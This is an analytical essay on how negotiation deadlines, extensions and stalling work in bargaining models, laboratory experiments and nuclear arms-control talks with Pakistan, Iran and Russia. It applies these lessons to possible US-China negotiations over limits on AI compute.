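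Some deadlines are hard to prove. An election date is public, but any government can claim that its political support will collapse in the spring. A rival that doubts the claim may keep conceding slowly, and if the claim is false, the government will look foolish when its support lasts into the summer.

Esade's *Tik tok tactics* distinguishes final deadlines, which hurt everyone if no deal arrives in time, from the costs of time, which may fall on one side. On this reasoning, a government should tell its rival that it can't sign after June, but not that it loses 3 points for every month of waiting. In Rubinstein's model, revealing that loss would reduce its share.

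Disclosing a deadline also fails if the other side doesn't want a deal, as may be true of a government that is stalling. A follower that thought it was about to win the race, for example, would be glad to learn that the leader had only three months left.

### Why the parties wait until the last day

The last person to make an offer has a large advantage when time is short, but in the simplest models both sides foresee this and settle on the first day. Several other models explain why they might not.

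One explanation for waiting until the deadline is that an early offer can make the rival harder to satisfy. Fershtman and Seidmann (1993) assume that a party that rejects an offer can't accept a worse one later. A delegation that has publicly turned down 40 per cent would be in a similar position, because it would find 35 per cent hard to justify at home. Damiano, Li and Suen (2011) summarise the result in *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, writing that the parties wait until the deadline to agree if they are patient enough.

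A two-round example shows why both sides do better to make no offers until the last day. Two patient states are dividing 100, and a coin toss will decide which makes the last offer. If nobody makes an offer before then, the winner of the toss takes nearly everything, so each state expects about 50. Suppose A offers 40 early on and B refuses. If B wins the toss, it still takes nearly 100, but if A wins, A has to give B at least 40. Refusing is therefore worth about 70 to B. An early offer of 60 would have raised that to about 80. B should refuse any early offer that A could sensibly make, and each refusal would leave A worse off than if it had made no offer.

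*Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (Ma and Manove, 1993) adds a random delay between sending an offer and its arrival. Suppose proposals take up to ten days to pass through ministries and translators, with every delay equally likely. If B receives an offer with two days left, a counter-offer has only a 20 per cent chance of arriving in time, so B should accept anything above 20 out of 100. With five days left, B might hold out for more.

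A therefore wants its offer to arrive late, but can't control when it does. An offer that A sends four days before the deadline has a 60 per cent chance of missing it. In Ma and Manove's equilibrium, the parties hold back at first, then make and reject offers, and agree late if they agree at all. Sometimes they miss the deadline even though both want a deal. The expected split is close to even, because neither side can be sure of making the last offer.

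Under the first model, the talks stay quiet until a sudden agreement on the last day. Under the second, the parties reject a burst of offers before the deadline, and there is a real chance they fail to agree. If governments miss a deadline in this second way, the failure alone is not a sign of stalling.

Fuchs and Skrzypacz (2013) studied negotiations in which one side doesn't know how much the other would gain from a deal. They found that when missing the deadline has worse consequences, the parties reach more deals, and a larger share of those deals come at the last moment.

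Suppose A can make one final demand and knows only that B's gain from a treaty is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A's best demand is 50, which B will accept half the time. If failure would leave each side 20 worse off than it is today, perhaps because both would start an emergency chip programme, A's best demand is still 50, but B will accept it 70 per cent of the time.

A government that makes failure as painful as possible can get more deals and still leave the two sides worse off in total, as happens in this example. The 20 per cent of cases that now end in a deal instead of failing add 8 points to the average joint gain. But 30 per cent still fail, and each failure leaves the two sides a combined 40 points worse off than before, which takes 12 points off the average.

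### How long a deadline should be

In most of these models, a shorter deadline would waste less time. More time can help if each party learns something from how long the other holds out. Damiano and colleagues model such a case, in which two parties have to choose between two plans. Each prefers its own plan, and only it knows whether that plan is good. Either can give in at any moment, and waiting leaves both worse off. If neither gives in by the deadline, a coin toss decides.

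The two plans could be an American and a Chinese method of inspecting data centres. Say a good method is worth 10 points to each government and an ordinary one 4, and a government gets 2 extra points if the two agree on its own method, because its companies would sell the equipment. At most one of the methods is good, and a government that has a good method never gives it up.

A government whose method is ordinary would get 6 from its own. The rival's would bring it 10 if good and 4 if ordinary. It should therefore prefer the rival's method unless it thinks the chance that this one is ordinary too is above two thirds. The general formula for this threshold is

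*(good value − ordinary value − private benefit) / (good value − ordinary value)*

which here is (10 − 4 − 2) / (10 − 4), or two thirds.

A government with an ordinary method gives in at some random time if its estimate of the probability that both methods are ordinary starts above the threshold and the deadline is far enough away. Each month that the rival doesn't give in is evidence that the rival's method is good, so the government's estimate falls. Near the deadline, governments stop conceding because they lose little by holding on until the end.

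If the estimate has fallen below two thirds by the last day, a government with an ordinary method concedes just before the deadline. If the estimate is still above two thirds, the government holds on and leaves the choice to the coin toss, which Damiano and colleagues call a deadlock. Extending the deadline makes a deadlock less harmful because governments with ordinary methods have more time to concede earlier. If they were going to concede on the last day anyway, an extension only wastes time.

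The best deadline is therefore the shortest that gets governments with ordinary methods to concede by the end. A much shorter one does more harm than good, because both sides wait for it to pass without conceding. If a government already thinks the rival's method is probably good, the best deadline is zero, and the two can agree at once. The best deadline is also zero when both are nearly certain that neither method is good, because learning would take too long to be worthwhile. Damiano and colleagues cite a similar rule in Virginia, where couples must separate for six months before a divorce, or for a year if they are disputing the care of a child.

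In real talks, a missed deadline would probably lead to a continued race rather than the model's coin toss, which would make holding out less attractive. Governments could also compensate each other, which the model rules out. Still, the model suggests that an extension is more useful when the parties still disagree about something they can find out, such as which inspection method works, than when they are only arguing about shares.

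### Refusing an ultimatum

A late offer is powerful because the other side is expected to accept almost anything on the last day. A party that can't adjust to the date may not. Wittbrodt (2026), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, models a party that can't tell which round of the talks it is in. The model can also describe a party that knows the date but can't act on it. Wittbrodt's example is a committee whose instructions about which proposals it may accept are the same on the last day as on the first.

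Suppose a proposer and a responder have two rounds to agree on one of two treaties. The first treaty gives the proposer 80 and the responder 40, and the second reverses those numbers. Failure gives both nothing, and neither discounts the future. If the responder could track the rounds, it would expect the proposer to insist on the first treaty until the end, so it would accept that treaty at once.

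If the responder can't track the rounds, the talks have several equilibria. In the one Wittbrodt considers most relevant, the responder accepts the worse treaty half the time, whatever the round. The proposer starts with its favourite treaty and, if refused, offers the other one half the time in round two. The results are:

| Outcome | Probability | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
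| Proposer's treaty in round one | 50% | 80 | 40 |
| Responder's treaty in round two | 25% | 40 | 80 |
| Proposer's treaty in round two | 12.5% | 80 | 40 |
| No deal | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |

The responder's inflexibility raises its average payoff from 40 to 45 points and lowers the proposer's from 80 to 60. Failure is more likely when the responder is more patient, because the proposer then concedes less often in the last round.

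A delegation with fixed instructions could use this to resist an ultimatum on a compute limit, if the other side knew about the instructions. The model is less useful for bargaining over exact shares. Wittbrodt finds that side payments weaken the effect, and that impatient parties can then agree at once. A head of government could also change the delegation's instructions on the last night, and if the other side expected this, the delegation would lose its protection.

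### Deadlines in the laboratory

Economists have observed the deadline effect in many experiments. In 1988, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker found that agreements bunched near the end of the time allowed. According to Gneezy and colleagues, changing the bargaining conditions affected this bunching far less than it affected other parts of the outcome. Giving people full information doesn't speed up agreement much either, according to Bannikova and colleagues.

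Gneezy and colleagues designed a game to test whether people delay on purpose. A proposer and a responder divided 25 tokens worth five cents each. The proposer could make any number of offers. After each refusal, the proposer had to raise the offer by at least one token or end the game, which left both players with nothing.

Without a deadline, selfish and fully rational players should reach a deal that gives the responder 24 tokens, because the proposer always does better by raising its offer than by leaving. A deadline should reverse this result, because the proposer can wait until the last second and offer one token, leaving the responder no time to demand more. Ninety-six people, mostly students in the Boston area, each played 25 rounds with no deadline, a three-minute deadline or a one-minute deadline.

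| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder's average share in a deal, out of 25 | 13.34 | 11.48 | 10.52 |
| Games that ended in a deal | 87% | 80% | 78% |
| Proposer's average per game, counting failures as zero | 10.2 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| Responder's average per game, counting failures as zero | 11.7 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

The deadline moved the terms towards the proposer, as theory predicts, but by 2 or 3 tokens rather than the predicted 23. It also caused more negotiations to fail, so the responders lost more than the proposers gained. With a one-minute deadline, the responders' average fell by 3.4 tokens a game, while the proposers' rose by 1.1.

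The timing of deals was closer to the theory. With a one-minute deadline, 87.5 per cent of deals came in the last ten seconds, and with a three-minute deadline, about 76 per cent came in the last 20 seconds. With no deadline, 42 per cent of deals came in the first 40 seconds, compared with 15 per cent under the three-minute deadline, and the final offer came about a minute earlier on average. A deadline meant to hurry people can therefore slow them down if it leaves enough time for one of them to use it to put pressure on the other.

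In a second version, the proposer could leave one responder and start again with another. Responders accepted an average of 10.6 tokens without a deadline and 8.45 with a three-minute deadline. Almost every game ended in a deal. The leader in compute talks would have no equally important second follower to turn to, so the results with one responder are the better guide.

Failures rose much more sharply in an experiment that Karagözoğlu and Kocher reported in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (2019). They paired 360 students at Bilkent University in Turkey, who acted as department heads dividing a salary budget. A general knowledge quiz decided who was the higher performer in each pair. In the scenario, the company had previously paid the higher performer twice as much, so that student could cite the precedent, while the other could argue for an equal split. The students could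 make offers and send messages in any order, but each pair bargained only once.

Of the pairs given ten minutes to agree, 4.5 per cent failed, compared with 31.4 per cent of those given 90 seconds and 38.1 per cent of those given 45 seconds. Even with 45 seconds, the students made several offers, so they hadn't simply run out of time to type. Time pressure increased failures most when the two opening proposals were far apart. Pairs who reached agreement under time pressure were less likely to split the money equally, but their opening proposals and concessions were much the same as those of pairs with more time.

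The experiment gives less support to the deadline effect itself. Last-moment deals made up a larger share of agreements under time pressure, but the difference disappears when the analysis includes the pairs that failed to agree. A negotiator who looked only at successful talks would see many late deals and might miss how often talks under the same pressure failed.

Other research suggests that time pressure is less harmful. Most of the experiments that Stuhlmacher and colleagues reviewed in 1998 found that it made people concede and cooperate more. In a bargaining game run by Sutter and colleagues (2003), people refused about 60 per cent of take-it-or-leave-it offers under a tight time limit, against 20 per cent without one, but this difference disappeared when they repeated the game with new partners.

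The Bilkent experiment is probably the closest of these to compute talks, because two governments would have competing ideas of a fair limit and little practice at this kind of negotiation. But a treaty deadline would give them months, with staff to do the arithmetic, and no experiment shows what the equivalent of 90 seconds would be. The evidence supports a warning against short deadlines when the opening positions are far apart, but it doesn't establish how many weeks would be too few.

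### When the parties expect an extension

A deadline puts pressure on the parties only if they think the talks will end when it passes. But two governments close to a deal on the last evening would both rather talk for another week than lose it. If they set the date themselves, they can predict this from the start, so they have less reason to concede before the deadline.

Suppose A makes a final offer on the last day. If B refuses, the parties may extend the talks and later divide the surplus of 100 equally. If they don't extend the talks, both get nothing. With no chance of an extension, B should accept almost any offer. With a 50 per cent chance, refusing is worth 25 to B, so A has to offer at least that much. With a 90 per cent chance, A has to offer at least 45, so the deadline lowers B's share by only 5 from an equal split.

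Each extension makes the next one easier to expect. If B starts with no idea how often such deadlines hold, a standard rule for learning from a run of similar events, Laplace's rule of succession, gives these figures:

| Extensions so far | Chance of another | Least that B should accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 1 | 67% | 33 |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5 |
| 3 | 80% | 40 |

With these numbers, the first extension does the most damage. B might also gain from the extra time itself. If it could install chips worth 5 points during an extension, after three extensions it should refuse anything below 44. A government in that position has two reasons to let a deadline pass, and it may offer a small concession the night before to keep the talks going.

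A deadline can end the talks even if one side doubts it. Suppose A will walk away at the deadline, but B thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of an extension. A offers 30, B holds out for 45, and both get nothing. The deadline has ended the talks without producing the early concessions that it might have produced if B had believed it. A government that means its deadline to be final therefore has to convince its rival that it is, which is difficult after a history of extensions.

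An analyst can judge how firm a deadline is by asking who can move it and what they would lose by doing so. A date that two ministers can change by telephone is much weaker than one that can be changed only by a vote in a hostile legislature, though the legislature may vote for an extension if the alternative looks bad enough. Previous extensions are weaker evidence that a deadline will move again if the circumstances were different, for instance if a technical problem that the parties have since solved caused the earlier delays.

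### Four dates in talks on compute

Governments negotiating a compute limit could face deadlines that differ in all of these respects.

| Deadline | Who faces it | Who knows the date | What sets it | Can anyone move it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry of a treaty or interim freeze | Both sides | Both | The parties | Yes, if both agree |
| End of the American president's term | The United States, and perhaps both | Both | The constitution | No |
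| Planned training run | The state planning it, and perhaps its rival | Perhaps only the planner | The planner | Yes, the planner alone |
| Dangerous capability threshold | Both sides | Nobody | Technical progress | Only by slowing development |

The expiry date of a temporary agreement may be less firm than it looks in the signed text. If both sides still wanted the agreement, they would probably extend it, and each would expect the other to do so. But a government that wanted to resume building could demand better terms for an extension, since it would lose little if the agreement lapsed. Extending a freeze would still do less harm than extending talks without one, because the freeze would stop both sides from building while they negotiated.

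An American election would put pressure on both sides only if Beijing thought the next president would be harder to deal with. Suppose the current president offers Beijing a deal worth 45 points. If Beijing sees a 60 per cent chance that the next president will offer 50, waiting is worth 30 and it should sign now. If it sees a 90 per cent chance of an offer worth 60, waiting is worth 54 and it has a reason to delay. Moore's point about one-sided deadlines applies only to the first case, because in the second the negotiations would continue under the next president.

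The practical deadline would also come before the term ends in January 2029, perhaps months before. An agreement that needed the Senate's consent would have to leave time for a debate and a vote.

A planned training run is a weaker deadline because the planner can postpone it without asking anyone. If the leader announced that it would start its largest run on 1 July unless the follower signed, the follower might suspect a bluff, or suspect that the leader would start the run even if the follower signed. The talks could also continue after 1 July, as labour talks do after a contract expires, but the leader would be nearer to a stronger model and less willing to accept the old terms.

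Deciding whether to disclose the date would be harder for the leader than it was in Moore's experiments. If the run would make a treaty impossible, disclosing its date would give the follower a reason to settle before it started. But disclosure would also reveal how far the leader had got, and might persuade the follower to bring forward a run of its own. Keeping the date secret would let the leader avoid both problems, but the follower would then concede too slowly, as B did when it thought it had a year.

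Some threshold of AI capability might make a limit useless or a catastrophe likely, but nobody knows when developers would reach it, and they might recognise it only afterwards. Damiano and colleagues summarise a model by Yildiz (2004) in which overconfident parties wait until just before a known deadline to agree. This deadline effect disappears when the parties are unsure when the deadline will arrive.

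If the threshold is certain to arrive in 33 months, two governments could talk for two years without losing anything and then settle in a rush. If it instead has a 3 per cent chance of arriving each month, the average wait is still about 33 months, but each month of delay reduces the treaty's expected value by 3 per cent from the beginning. The threshold then has a 31 per cent chance of arriving within the first year, and there is no last day on which either side could make a final offer.

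An unknown date should therefore encourage earlier agreement than a known one, provided both governments take the risk seriously. But they may judge the risk differently. If the leader's own tests showed that its next model would cross the threshold in March, the leader would have a hidden deadline while the follower still thought there was plenty of time. Sharing the tests would give the follower a reason to hurry, but it would also reveal the leader's most sensitive results. If both governments then expected the model to cross the threshold in March, they might again have a date to wait for.

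## The record in arms control

Governments have negotiated limits on nuclear weapons, troops and enriched uranium for decades, and during some of those talks one side kept building up what the talks were meant to limit. Six cases allow a rough check on the theory. The main questions in each case are who stood to gain from delay, what happened to the weapons or material in the meantime, what deadline the parties faced and what ended the delay. Each delay can also be explained by something other than stalling, such as fear of a neighbour or a dispute about inspections, and the evidence doesn't always show which explanation is right.

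### Pakistan and the fissile material ban

Nuclear weapons need fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A ban on making more of it for weapons would leave existing stocks alone, much as a freeze on chips at existing levels would. The UN General Assembly called for such a ban on 16 December 1993, as the EastWest Institute's *Pakistan's Stance on Fissile Material* (2011) recounts. Negotiations have taken place for only a few weeks, in 1998.

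The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was responsible for negotiating a fissile material cutoff treaty. Its 65 members decide everything by consensus, so one state can keep talks from starting. In January 2010 Pakistan's ambassador said his country could not accept negotiations "in the foreseeable future", according to *Pakistan has blocked the start of talks on a Fissile Material (Cutoff)* (2010) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. Zughni's *Pakistan Blocks CD Agenda Again* reports that Pakistan blocked the conference's programme again in March 2012, and that by then it had been the only country doing so for several years.

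Pakistan says the ban would lock in India's larger stock. It also objects that in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most nuclear exports, lifted its restrictions on trade with India but not with Pakistan. India can now run power stations on imported uranium and save its own for weapons. Ambassador Zamir Akram was still giving both reasons in June 2014, according to IPFM's *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014).

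Akram had openly explained the purpose of the delay in a 2011 interview, Arms Control Today's *The South Asian Nuclear Balance*. He said Pakistan needed time to produce enough material for a reliable deterrent, and a treaty concluded before then would prevent that. The interviewer asked why Pakistan didn't want an immediate freeze, since India could produce more and the gap would only widen. Akram replied that Pakistan had to build up enough for its deterrent to be credible even if a gap remained. An analyst who looked only at the ratio of the two stocks would have expected Pakistan to want a treaty quickly.

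He also explained why Pakistan blocked the talks from starting instead of joining them and dragging them out. He said the major powers already knew what they wanted, and he didn't expect the negotiations to take long. A state that expects short talks therefore has to stall earlier, while the agenda is being set.

Akram said Pakistan would lift its veto and enter negotiations, even on an ambiguous mandate, if it got the same trade waiver as India. When the interviewer pointed out that a waiver would do little for Pakistan's weapons stock, Akram answered that it would put the two countries on a par. Pakistan may therefore have wanted equal status as well as time, but it never received the waiver, so nobody knows whether it would have entered negotiations.

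The wait has lasted longer than its defenders predicted. The EastWest Institute's commentary quotes the Pakistani analyst Shireen Mazari, who said early in 2011 that Pakistan might accept the treaty in "about five to seven years", once its plutonium production had picked up. That meant between 2016 and 2018. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan rejects fissile material ban* (2024) reports that Pakistan was still calling the treaty a non-starter in October 2024, and IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) lists both countries as still producing material for military use.

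Pakistan has not gained on India in the meantime. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that India had 80 to 100 warheads at the start of 2011 and Pakistan had 90 to 110. SIPRI's estimates for January 2026 are 190 for India and about 170 for Pakistan, as reported in The Pen PK's *How Many Nuclear Weapons Do India and Pakistan Have?*. The numbers are rough, but Pakistan seems to have gone from level or slightly ahead to slightly behind during a delay meant to keep it from falling behind. It does have many more warheads than in 2011, which was Akram's stated aim.

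The usual alternative explanation for Pakistan's veto is fear of India. USIP's *Bleak Outlook for 2011 Conference on Disarmament* (2011) attributes the veto to strategic and security concerns, and Pakistan's worry about civilian material has some basis. IPFM estimates that India owns 10 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, with only 0.4 tonnes of it under international safeguards. Ten tonnes would be enough for 1,250 bombs at 8 kilograms each, the amount international inspectors use as a yardstick. However, IPFM does not count the material as directly available for weapons, because India uses it in its first breeder reactor.

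Pakistan's fear is hard to separate from its stalling because what it gained from delay was security. Akram's interview is good evidence that Pakistan wanted more time, but much weaker evidence that Pakistan alone stopped the treaty. For years the United States refused to accept international verification. Arms Control Wonk's *Will Pakistan and India Break the Fissile Material Deadlock?* (2014) adds that non-aligned states found the proposal too modest and that Russia and China showed little enthusiasm. Akram said the established nuclear powers could turn their own production halts into a treaty outside the conference, but they never did. Some of them may have been content to let Pakistan take the blame.

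### Iran's work at Isfahan, 2003 to 2005

Iran's talks with Britain, France and Germany are better evidence of building during negotiations, because Iran's chief negotiator later described it. The dispute was over uranium enrichment. A conversion plant turns uranium ore concentrate (yellowcake) into uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6). Centrifuges then spin the gas to raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3.5 per cent and weapons use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and the same centrifuges can produce both. Iran was building its conversion plant at Isfahan and its centrifuge halls at Natanz.

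In September 2003 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, demanded a full account of Iran's past nuclear work, under threat of referral to the UN Security Council, which could impose sanctions. According to *Nuclear Decision-Making in Iran* (Kane 2006), Iran's leaders concluded that even full cooperation would not prevent a referral, so they debated how best to delay it. In October they agreed with three European foreign ministers to disclose past activities and suspend part of the programme, and the Europeans promised to resist American pressure for a referral.

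The negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, who later became Iran's president, told a council of senior officials that Iran had agreed to suspend work only in areas where it had no technical problems. He said that technicians were installing equipment at Isfahan while the diplomats talked in Tehran, and that the "calm environment" had allowed them to finish the plant. Kane also quotes him as saying that Iran had about 150 centrifuges when the talks began and about 500 by the time of the speech. In longer excerpts in The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words*, he argues that even fruitless talks would put off the Security Council for a year, during which Iran could work on the technology and prepare the public.

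The inspectors' records support the part about Isfahan. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) dates the first tests of the conversion lines to March 2004. By June the tests had produced 40 to 45 kilograms of UF6, and in August Iran began a larger test with 37 tonnes of yellowcake. When the agency objected that such tests amounted to producing feed for centrifuges, Iran replied that it had never promised not to produce feed. But the same report records a message of 10 November 2003 in which Iran made that promise. The suspension did have some effect at Natanz, where a group of 164 centrifuges shut down in November 2003 and was still idle in October 2004.

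Sources disagree about when Rouhani gave the speech. The Iran Primer dates it to mid-2005, and Kane to October or November 2004. Kane's date looks right, because a translation of Rouhani (2005), in *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*, ends with him telling his listeners to prepare to break their fast. Ramadan fell between mid-October and mid-November in 2004, and in 2005 it began only after the speech had appeared in print on 30 September. Rouhani was therefore describing the first, partial suspension, and his account is not evidence of what Iran did under the wider one that followed.

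Iran agreed to that wider suspension in Paris on 14 November 2004. This time it covered all conversion, and it was to begin about a week later. According to a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum, Iran rushed to process uranium before the deadline, denied doing so, and turned out to have made two tonnes of UF6. States negotiating a compute freeze would have the same reason to add compute quickly if it were counted only after they signed.

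The wider freeze reversed the effect of delay. Under the Paris text, circulated by the IAEA (2004), the suspension was voluntary, but Iran would maintain it while negotiations proceeded, so every extra month of talks was a month without conversion. Rouhani believed that the Europeans wanted a halt of several years. By the following summer, Iran was complaining about the slow pace, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Iran then rejected a European offer and restarted Isfahan on 8 August 2005. The Europeans halted the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Restarts Uranium Conversion*.

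Kane reads the speech as confirming that Iran negotiated only to gain time. But Rouhani had a motive to exaggerate, since he was defending himself against critics who thought he had conceded too much, and he published the speech during a quarrel with the new president's camp. He also told the council that he was "not without hope", and that Iran and the Europeans might each accept less than they wanted. A government that sincerely wanted a deal might also have finished the plant as insurance against failure. There is strong evidence that Iran planned to gain from the delay and did, but weaker evidence that it had ruled out an agreement.

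The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. Rouhani had hoped to gain a year, and Iran gained more than two. In April 2006 Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to 3.5 per cent.

### The interim freeze of 2013

In 2013 Iran accepted a freeze before the main bargaining began. The Joint Plan of Action, which it signed with six powers in Geneva on 24 November, stopped enrichment above 5 per cent and barred Iran from adding centrifuges. Iran also had to dilute or convert its roughly 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent and give inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants. In return it received sanctions relief worth about $7 billion over six months, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil money, released in instalments.

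The six-month freeze began on 20 January 2014, and the parties missed their July deadline for a deal. They extended the freeze to 24 November 2014 and then to 30 June 2015. In the final fortnight they moved the date three more times before reaching an agreement on 14 July. American negotiators had kept talking past 9 July, accepting a longer review by Congress. Under a US law passed that May, Congress would have 30 days to review a deal it received by 9 July and 60 days for one it received later that summer.

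The inspectors' monthly reports showed that by July 2014 Iran had diluted or converted all of its uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent, its most dangerous material. Critics, above all the Israeli government, had warned that Iran would instead use the talks to get closer to a bomb. Iran could still do some research on better centrifuges and collect about $700 million a month in unfrozen money, but the main sanctions on its oil and banks stayed in place. Neither side gained much by waiting or lost enough to have to walk out.

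The parties kept arguing about how many centrifuges Iran could run, for how many years, and how quickly sanctions would end, even after the freeze had removed most of the benefit of stalling. This makes it easier to believe that the delay was honest than it was in 2004. The repeated extensions should have made each new deadline less believable, yet the talks still produced a deal, perhaps partly because a missed date did little harm while the freeze held. The final agreement limited Iran to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for 15 years. The United States withdrew from it in May 2018, which gave Iran a reason to doubt later American promises.

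### The sixty-day deadline of 2025

President Trump gave Iran two months to reach a new agreement, in a letter he disclosed in March 2025. Talks began in Oman on 12 April with no freeze on enrichment. By the IAEA's estimates, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, grew from 275 kilograms on 8 February to 409 on 17 May and 441 on 13 June. The agency counts about 42 kilograms at that level as enough for one bomb, so the increase over those four months was enough for almost four.

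On 13 June Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several senior commanders and scientists. Trump pointed out that it was day 61. Negotiators had planned to meet for a sixth round on 15 June. American aircraft bombed Isfahan, Natanz and the underground plant at Fordow on 22 June, and a ceasefire took hold two days later.

Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium is consistent with stalling, but Iran had stepped up production in December 2024, before the talks, and may have been collecting material to trade away. The two sides also disagreed about whether Iran could keep enriching. Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff first suggested that it might continue at a low level, then demanded that it stop altogether, which Iran refused. Two months was very little time to settle that, even if both sides negotiated in good faith. The deadline's role in the attack is also uncertain, since Prime Minister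 Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024.

The second deadline was 18 October 2025, when the right to restore UN sanctions under the 2015 agreement would lapse. Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day procedure on 28 August and offered to extend the date if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The parties did not agree on terms, the Security Council voted down a Russian and Chinese proposal for six more months, and sanctions returned at the end of September. This deadline was hard to move because only the Security Council could postpone it, and the Europeans carried out their threat. They still had no deal at the end of 2025, and inspectors no longer knew where Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent was.

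### Fifteen years in Vienna

NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated over troop numbers in central Europe from October 1973 to February 1989, with no deadline, and did not agree on any reductions. Neither alliance built up its forces rapidly during the talks, so the delay can't be explained by a race to build stockpiles, which matters so much in talks over compute.

Holding the talks was useful in itself to both sides, one of the side effects Iklé described. In May 1971 Senator Mike Mansfield proposed halving the roughly 300,000 American troops in Europe. President Nixon's administration argued that the United States should not give away for nothing what it could trade for Soviet withdrawals, and the Senate rejected the proposal by 61 votes to 36. That argument worked only as long as there were negotiations to protect. The Soviet Union wanted a conference on European security that would recognise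 the continent's post-war borders, and agreeing to discuss troops helped it get one.

The delegates had a real disagreement over troop numbers. In 1976 the Warsaw Pact gave figures for its own forces that were more than 150,000 men below NATO's estimate. The West would not accept equal ceilings until the two sides agreed on how many troops were already there, and they never did. The American and Chinese governments could have the same argument over rented and smuggled chips.

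Later events suggest that the counting problem was not the only obstacle. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 men whatever the West did. New talks on tanks, artillery and aircraft opened in March 1989 and produced a treaty in 20 months, with a limit of 20,000 tanks for each alliance. The Soviet Union now wanted an agreement for economic and political reasons, and it accepted inspections on its territory that earlier leaders had refused. Because these changes came together, the record can't show how much of the fifteen years was due to secrecy and how much to a lack of interest in an agreement.

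### New START and the American election

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five years. In December 2019, President Vladimir Putin offered to extend it immediately and without conditions. The Trump administration held back because it wanted China to join and wanted limits on all warheads, including short-range ones, of which Russia has many more than the United States.

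The Trump administration delayed extending New START so that it could use the treaty's approaching expiry as pressure on Russia. It was not delaying to protect a build-up, because the treaty's limits stayed in force during the talks. In October 2020, less than three weeks before the American election, Putin proposed a one-year extension and then agreed to freeze all warheads for that year. The United States also wanted definitions and a way to verify the freeze, but Russia would not add those terms.

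Both governments had a serious argument. A freeze on warheads in storage is hard to verify, and a treaty between two countries does not limit a third that is building weapons. But Joe Biden had already promised to extend the treaty, so Russia could expect a better offer if it waited, and it got one. Biden took office on 20 January 2021, 16 days before the treaty was due to expire. Within a week, he and Putin agreed on a full five-year extension, which took effect on 3 February. It is unclear whether Russia was counting on this in October, since it might have refused the same inspections even without an upcoming election.

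New START's second expiry was harder to avoid because the treaty could not be extended again, so Russia and the United States would have needed a new one. In 2021, the approaching deadline had produced a last-minute extension, which required only one signature on an existing text. Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. According to Akhtar's *Managed Stability to Competitive Deterrence*, the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a legally binding successor.

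### From warheads to chips

| Talks | Who gained from delay | Build-up during the talks | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material ban | Pakistan, by its own account | No limit | It continues |
| Iran, 2003 to November 2004 | Iran | Partly frozen | A wider freeze |
| Iran, November 2004 to 2005 | The Europeans | Frozen | Iran's restart at Isfahan |
| Iran, 2013 to 2015 | Neither by much | Frozen | An agreement |
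| Iran, 2025 | Perhaps Iran | No limit | An attack |
| Vienna, 1973 to 1989 | Both, for outside reasons | No limit, but slow | A change in Soviet aims |
| New START, 2020 to 2021 | Russia, as it turned out | Capped by the treaty | A new American president |

This table can't give a reliable success rate. The cases were chosen because they were long, dramatic or well documented, so talks that ended quickly and quietly are missing. Four of the seven rows also concern the same dispute with Iran, whose negotiators had learned from the earlier rounds. The cases can show what is possible, such as a freeze changing which side complains about slow progress, but not how often it happens.

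A partial freeze on compute could fail as the first Iranian freeze did. If governments halted large training runs but let chip installation continue, a state could accept the halt and use the time during talks to fill its data centres with chips. Like Iran in late 2004, it would have finished the slow work while suspending only an activity it could resume at will.

Computing power would grow much faster during a delay than nuclear arsenals do. The world's military stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads in 2025, or a little over 1 per cent, to about 9,745, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, estimates that Pakistan makes enough fissile material each year for 14 to 27 warheads, or 8 to 16 per cent of its present arsenal. Iran's centrifuges more than tripled in about a year, which is closer to the pace of AI chips,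 whose sales measured in computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The balance between Pakistan and India has shifted only slightly in the more than 16 years of Pakistan's veto, but a 16-month delay in talks over compute could shift the balance between the parties more.

Civilian use would probably make a compute limit harder to accept than a ban on making plutonium for weapons. A country that stops making this plutonium gives up almost no commercial income, and most of the established nuclear powers had stopped before anyone required it. AI chips earn money every day, and Barnett notes that if governments didn't trust the methods for monitoring them, they might have to shut the chips down and let the rival's inspectors verify this, which would end that income. Pakistan's complaint about India's power stations would also apply to nearly every data centre, since the same chips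 can serve customers or train a prohibited model.

Governments may also fear AI less than they feared nuclear war. Finke argues that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed in the danger, and cites President Kennedy's reported view that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. No comparable crisis has yet led the United States and China to allow each other's inspectors into their data centres.

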